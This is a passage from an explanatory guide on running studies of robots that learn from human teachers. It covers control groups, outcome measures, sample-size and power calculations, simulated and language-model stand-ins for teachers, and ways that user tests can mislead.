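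Every teacher should get the same instructions and be told that the robot will have to manage alone afterwards. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), participants went through the instructions with a researcher, watched clips of successful and unsuccessful behaviour, and did a practice round. This reduces the number of people who fail because they misunderstood the task. It also gives participants help that an owner at home may not have, so the company should show only clips that it will also put in the manual. The company should also settle its questionnaires before the study starts. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) added a workload survey partway through its study, so it has no answers from the first three participants.

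The company then randomly assigns people to a robot with the prompt or the same robot without it. The prompt makes owners stop and think before each lesson, which might help by itself. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) shows how to control for this. Its 150 online participants taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle, in three groups of 50 that received different feedback on their teaching or none. All participants had to state their intentions in every round, even when the feedback didn't depend on their answers, so the groups differed only in the feedback. The company could likewise ask the second group to mark three places they like in the garden. This filler task has to be harmless, since marking valuable places made people worse teachers in the graph experiments.

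A second comparison, with randomly chosen examples, shows how much the teachers contribute. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), 20 students taught a learner that assumed its teacher was choosing examples to help it. The researchers then replaced the students with a program that chose at random. They concluded that the assumption helps only when it matches how the teacher chooses. If the garden robot learned just as well from random lessons, the company could not credit the robot's owners with the result.

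### What to measure

The main result is how well the robot performs alone. In *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Cui, Koppol and colleagues distinguish performance on the training examples, on new examples of the same kind, and on examples of a substantially different kind. For the garden robot, these could be the walks the owner taught, walks from other starting points in her yard, and walks in a neighbour's yard. They treat the accuracy of the teacher's feedback separately. The company should look at the algorithm if the robot fails despite accurate feedback, and at the interface first if the feedback is often wrong.

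To judge accuracy, the company has to know what the owner is trying to teach, so it has to assign her a goal. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) gives people target settings to teach a robot's controller, then measures how far the learned settings are from the targets.

The teacher's time should include time spent waiting for the robot. *Give Me an Example Like This* measured the time from the start of each method until the participant had given all 60 demonstrations. Participants then filled out the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire.

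The company also needs to know what share of owners succeed, because averages over successful teachers alone can mislead. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), 15 people corrected a simulated robot, and a trial failed if they needed more than 25 corrections or gave up. The researchers measured efficiency by the average number of corrections in successful trials. Suppose five of ten owners succeed without the prompt, with eight corrections each. With the prompt, five succeed with eight corrections each and another four with 18 each. The average rises from 8 to 12.4, so the prompt appears to make teaching harder, although four more people now have a working robot. If we count each failure as 25 corrections, the average falls from 16.5 to 13.7.

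### How many teachers

Suppose 60% of owners succeed without the prompt, and the company wants to detect a rise to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. It also wants 80% power, which is the probability of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of people it needs in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

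Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04 ≈ 78, so the company needs about 80 people per group, or 160 in total. It would need about 350 per group to detect a rise from 60% to only 70%.

Most studies are much smaller. Caine's *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* looked at every paper from the 2014 meeting of CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Sample sizes ranged from 1 to 916,000, and the most common was 12. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites the same research as reporting a median of 20 and a 75th percentile of 46. In robotics, *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) found an average of 60 people across 84 studies, and *Personality in Healthcare Human Robot Interaction (H-HRI)* (2020) found an average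 of 44.7 in a narrower field. A few large studies can raise these averages, so a typical study is probably smaller.

The table shows the chance that a study of each size would detect the rise from 60% to 80%, with participants split evenly between the two groups. The formula gives only rough estimates for the smallest samples.

| People in total | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|
| 12 | 12% |
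| 20 | 17% |
| 46 | 33% |
| 60 | 41% |
| 160 | 81% |

Not every study needs 160 people. Many papers at CHI report interviews or early trials, and a dozen people are often enough to reveal a usability problem, such as a button that nobody notices. Small experiments can also detect large effects. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) reports a power analysis done afterwards. With 25 participants, the experiment would have clearly supported one of its hypotheses only 41% of the time, but a follow-up experiment had 90% power for a measure on which the difference was larger. Readers often can't tell whether a small study had enough participants to detect the effect it was looking for. *Have I Got the Power?*, by Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, found that most papers at recent conferences on human-robot interaction did not report a power analysis.

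A small study can also mislead when it finds an effect. Suppose each group has 20 people and 12 succeed without the prompt. The difference is significant only if at least 18 succeed with it, a gap of 30 percentage points. If the prompt's true effect is 20 points, a company that acts only on significant results would overestimate it by at least half.

The study needs fewer people if everyone teaches both versions, with half starting on each. If 5% of people succeed only without the prompt and 25% succeed only with it, fewer than 60 people are enough. But someone who has used the prompt may keep thinking about what the robot doesn't know after the prompt is removed, as people did in the graph experiments, so separate groups are safer for this feature.

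### Programs that stand in for people

Researchers can't recruit 160 people for every code change, so they often use a simulated teacher, a program that answers in a person's place. The simplest is a perfect oracle, which has access to the true reward and always picks the clip with the higher total. If an algorithm can't learn from an oracle, the programmer has probably made a mistake, and there is little point in testing with people yet.

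The next kind is an oracle with random errors. *B-Pref* (2021), a widely used set of tests for learning from comparisons, contains several. One chooses the better clip with a probability that depends on the difference in reward, using the same type of formula as reward models. Another answers wrongly a fixed share of the time. Others skip a pair when both clips are bad, call two similar clips equal, or give more weight to the end of a clip. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses a version of this approach, with 10% mistakes and 10% missing answers, or 20% mistakes and 25% missing answers in a harsher test. Its oracle skips questions at random, whereas a person is more likely to skip the hard ones.

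The third kind is a model fitted to recordings of real people, as the best simulated builder for AssistanceZero was. Such a model can reproduce habits that its designer didn't think of, but only habits that the recorded people showed in the situations they faced.

### Why random error is the wrong stand-in

Suppose the garden robot passes five places on its way to the door and at each one asks its teacher 15 times which way to go. One teacher gives a wrong answer a fifth of the time, at random. If the robot follows the majority of her answers, it has a 99.6% chance of being right at each place and a 98% chance of being right at all five. Another teacher also gets a fifth of her answers wrong, but all her mistakes are about one of the five places, a corner she sees at a bad angle from her window. The robot will get that corner wrong however many times it asks, so it never reaches the door.

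Both teachers are 80% accurate, but asking the second one more questions makes the robot more confident in its mistake. A designer who tests only with the first teacher would miss this and conclude that asking more questions solves the problem. The research that Hilpert and colleagues cite suggests that real teachers are more like the second teacher.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object to random error on these grounds. The Boltzmann distribution, the formula from the section on demonstrations, treats people as rational apart from occasional mistakes. They argue that a model of human feedback should be personal, because a novice and an expert can judge different things. It should also depend on the context, since a doctor may evaluate an AI system's advice more carefully than someone using an assistant on their phone. And it should change over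 time, because people learn and get tired. They consider *B-Pref* a promising step, but point out that its errors are based on neither research on cognitive biases nor human data. Their paper is a call for research and contains no experiment.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), agents learned video games less well from people than from a simulated teacher. People mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs of clips they compared. Adding random mistakes at the same rate to the simulated teacher's answers made little difference in most games and did serious harm in only one, so random mistakes explain only part of the gap.

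*Preference Transformer* (2023) compared human and oracle answers about the same pairs and found that they often disagreed. In a maze, for example, the person considered which way a simulated ant was heading, which the oracle missed. Two older kinds of reward model did worse with human answers than with the oracle's, while the paper's new method did well with both. The people were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well, so careless or untrained raters can't explain the disagreements.

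*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one combination of methods did much worse with a simulated teacher than with people. Designers therefore can't always correct for a simulation by lowering their expectations, since a simulation can also lead a company to drop a design that would have worked.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) describes a better model of error, in which randomness applies to a person's whole policy instead of to each action separately. Someone who takes a bad route once will probably take it again, so the agent can learn that person's habits within a short episode. In experiments, this model predicted human behaviour better than a model that treated errors as independent noise. Some robots correct for each teacher's habits directly. In *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability*, Gombolay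 describes a method that learns whether someone tends to steer too late or too hard, and adjusts that person's corrections on a new task.

Simulated teachers are still useful for finding programming errors and for showing how an algorithm reacts to a particular fault. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reasonably calls such tests "indicative". The company could make them more informative by giving its simulated owner one corner it can't see, a habit of praising the robot for where it is, and a tendency to stop praising over time. But none of these programs could test the prompt, because the prompt reminds owners what the robot doesn't know, and a simulated owner already has that information.

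### Language models as teachers

A language model can at least read the prompt. In a study presented in April 2026, Harootonian and colleagues tested how 12 language models teach, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the same task as in their experiments with people, in which a teacher reveals one link on a map to a learner, and described the maps to the models as lists of numbers. Each model typically went through the 40 lessons 30 to 40 times, and each run counted as one simulated teacher.

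The score for a lesson is the expected gain from the chosen link, divided by the gain from the best one. In the earlier example, a teacher who revealed the link from B to D would score 4.3 / 6, or 0.72. The distribution of people's average scores had two peaks, but most of the models scored close to an ideal teacher who reasons about what the learner knows. The formula for such a teacher also fitted most models' choices best. GPT-4o came closest to people in both the average and the spread of its scores.

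Most of the models scored lower on the maps where people scored lower. The study reports how strongly 11 models' scores correlated with people's. Seven had correlations between about 0.76 and 0.89, two had weaker ones, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick had no statistically significant correlation. A model can have a high correlation and still make far fewer mistakes than people do. For example, if people average 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on three maps and a model averages 0.9, 0.95 and 1, the correlation is perfect.

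The result that matters most to the company is that the exercise behind its prompt, which helped people teach better, did not reliably help the language models. The models could mark the links that the learner was unlikely to know, but some taught worse afterwards, especially after marking the links to valuable places. A company that had tested its prompt only on language models would probably have dropped a feature that helps people. Harootonian and colleagues suggest that people are tempted to take shortcuts because reasoning about a learner takes effort, and that it may not take language models the same effort. They also warn that a good fit doesn't prove that a model reasons about the learner, because it could have learned a complicated shortcut that gives the same answers.

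These results support using a language model before testing with people, to find out which lessons are likely to be hard or to check that the instructions make sense. They don't support using one to estimate how many owners will fail or whether a reminder will help them. Forty runs of one model also can't replace 40 people, because more runs measure that model more precisely but add no information about how much people differ.

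Results can also depend heavily on which model simulates the user. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), an AI assistant helped a simulated user in a virtual kitchen. With the same assistant, the share of tasks completed in time was 28.9% when Gemini 3.1 Pro played the user, 23.3% with GPT-6 Astra and 2.2% with the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B.

It is also hard to check whether a simulated user is realistic. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, spoiled simulated users in ten ways, such as changing their goals, making them stop early or telling them to approve broken work. Three published evaluation methods detected only five or six of the ten faults, and their combined scores favoured the users who approved broken work over the unspoiled ones. The researchers' own method detected all ten, but they designed it after seeing where the others fell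 short. These simulated users were ordering work from an agent, not teaching it, but a simulated teacher who approved of everything would also hide the faults that a test should reveal.

### How tests with people can mislead

A test with real people can also go wrong, often because the session is too short. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that people tend to give less feedback as time goes on, so a half-hour test may capture teaching that an owner won't keep up for a month. The session may be too short if a trend is still under way when it ends, such as falling feedback or a robot that is still improving. To check, the company can compare the first and last thirds of the session and bring some owners back a week later.

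Participants may also be better or more persistent teachers than the owners will be. *GUIDE* (2024) had 50 people train agents and gave them cognitive tests. The 15 with the highest test scores trained better agents than the group did on average, and some of the reported results come from those 15 alone. A company that saw only these results would expect too much of its customers. A study may overstate how well owners will teach if its results rise with test scores or technical experience. It may also overstate how long they will persist if nobody gives up, because participants may be staying for the money. The company can record each person's experience, report the results for everyone, and let people stop at any time with full pay. Lending a few robots to households would show whether people teach them without being paid.

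A subtler problem is that teachers adapt to the robot. They may learn to praise it earlier or avoid words it misunderstands, and researchers may then credit the algorithm with the teachers' improvement. If teachers have adapted, each person's second robot will learn faster than their first, although both started untrained. But Gombolay cites research in which people got worse at teaching a robot when they had only its attempts to go by.

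*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) suggests a way to separate the two. Its 26 participants first chose ten demonstrations without guidance, and the robot then guided their teaching. The researchers later tested whether people chose better demonstrations for a similar task for which they had received no guidance. If they do, the guidance has improved the teacher. The company could also train both versions of its robot on the same recorded demonstrations. This wouldn't work for live praise, because the praise refers to actions that the other robot may never have taken.

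Averages can hide that a feature helps some teachers and harms others. Suppose 60% of owners judge each move and 40% praise the robot for being in the right place, and half of each group succeed with the old design. A new design raises success to 90% in the first group and lowers it to 30% in the second. Overall success rises from 50% to 66%, so the company might release the new design even though it works less well for 40% of owners. Plotting each teacher's results separately will reveal the problem as a wide spread or two peaks, as in the graph experiments. A short exercise before the test can sort people by style. The company should then plan for more people, because 80 owners per version would leave only about 32 per version in the smaller group.

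Finally, a result may hold for only one task. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi mention a way of using human feedback that worked well for all kinds of users in a grid world but was ineffective in a version of Super Mario, even with expert users. Similarly, the sign reader did well in the yard but poorly in the row of four tiles. A task can also be too easy to show any difference. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* added a harder task after its first turned out to be very simple. If nearly everyone succeeds with both versions, or nearly everyone fails, the company has learned little about the prompt. It should add a second task that makes a different demand on the learner, such as moving the door after the robot has mastered the path.
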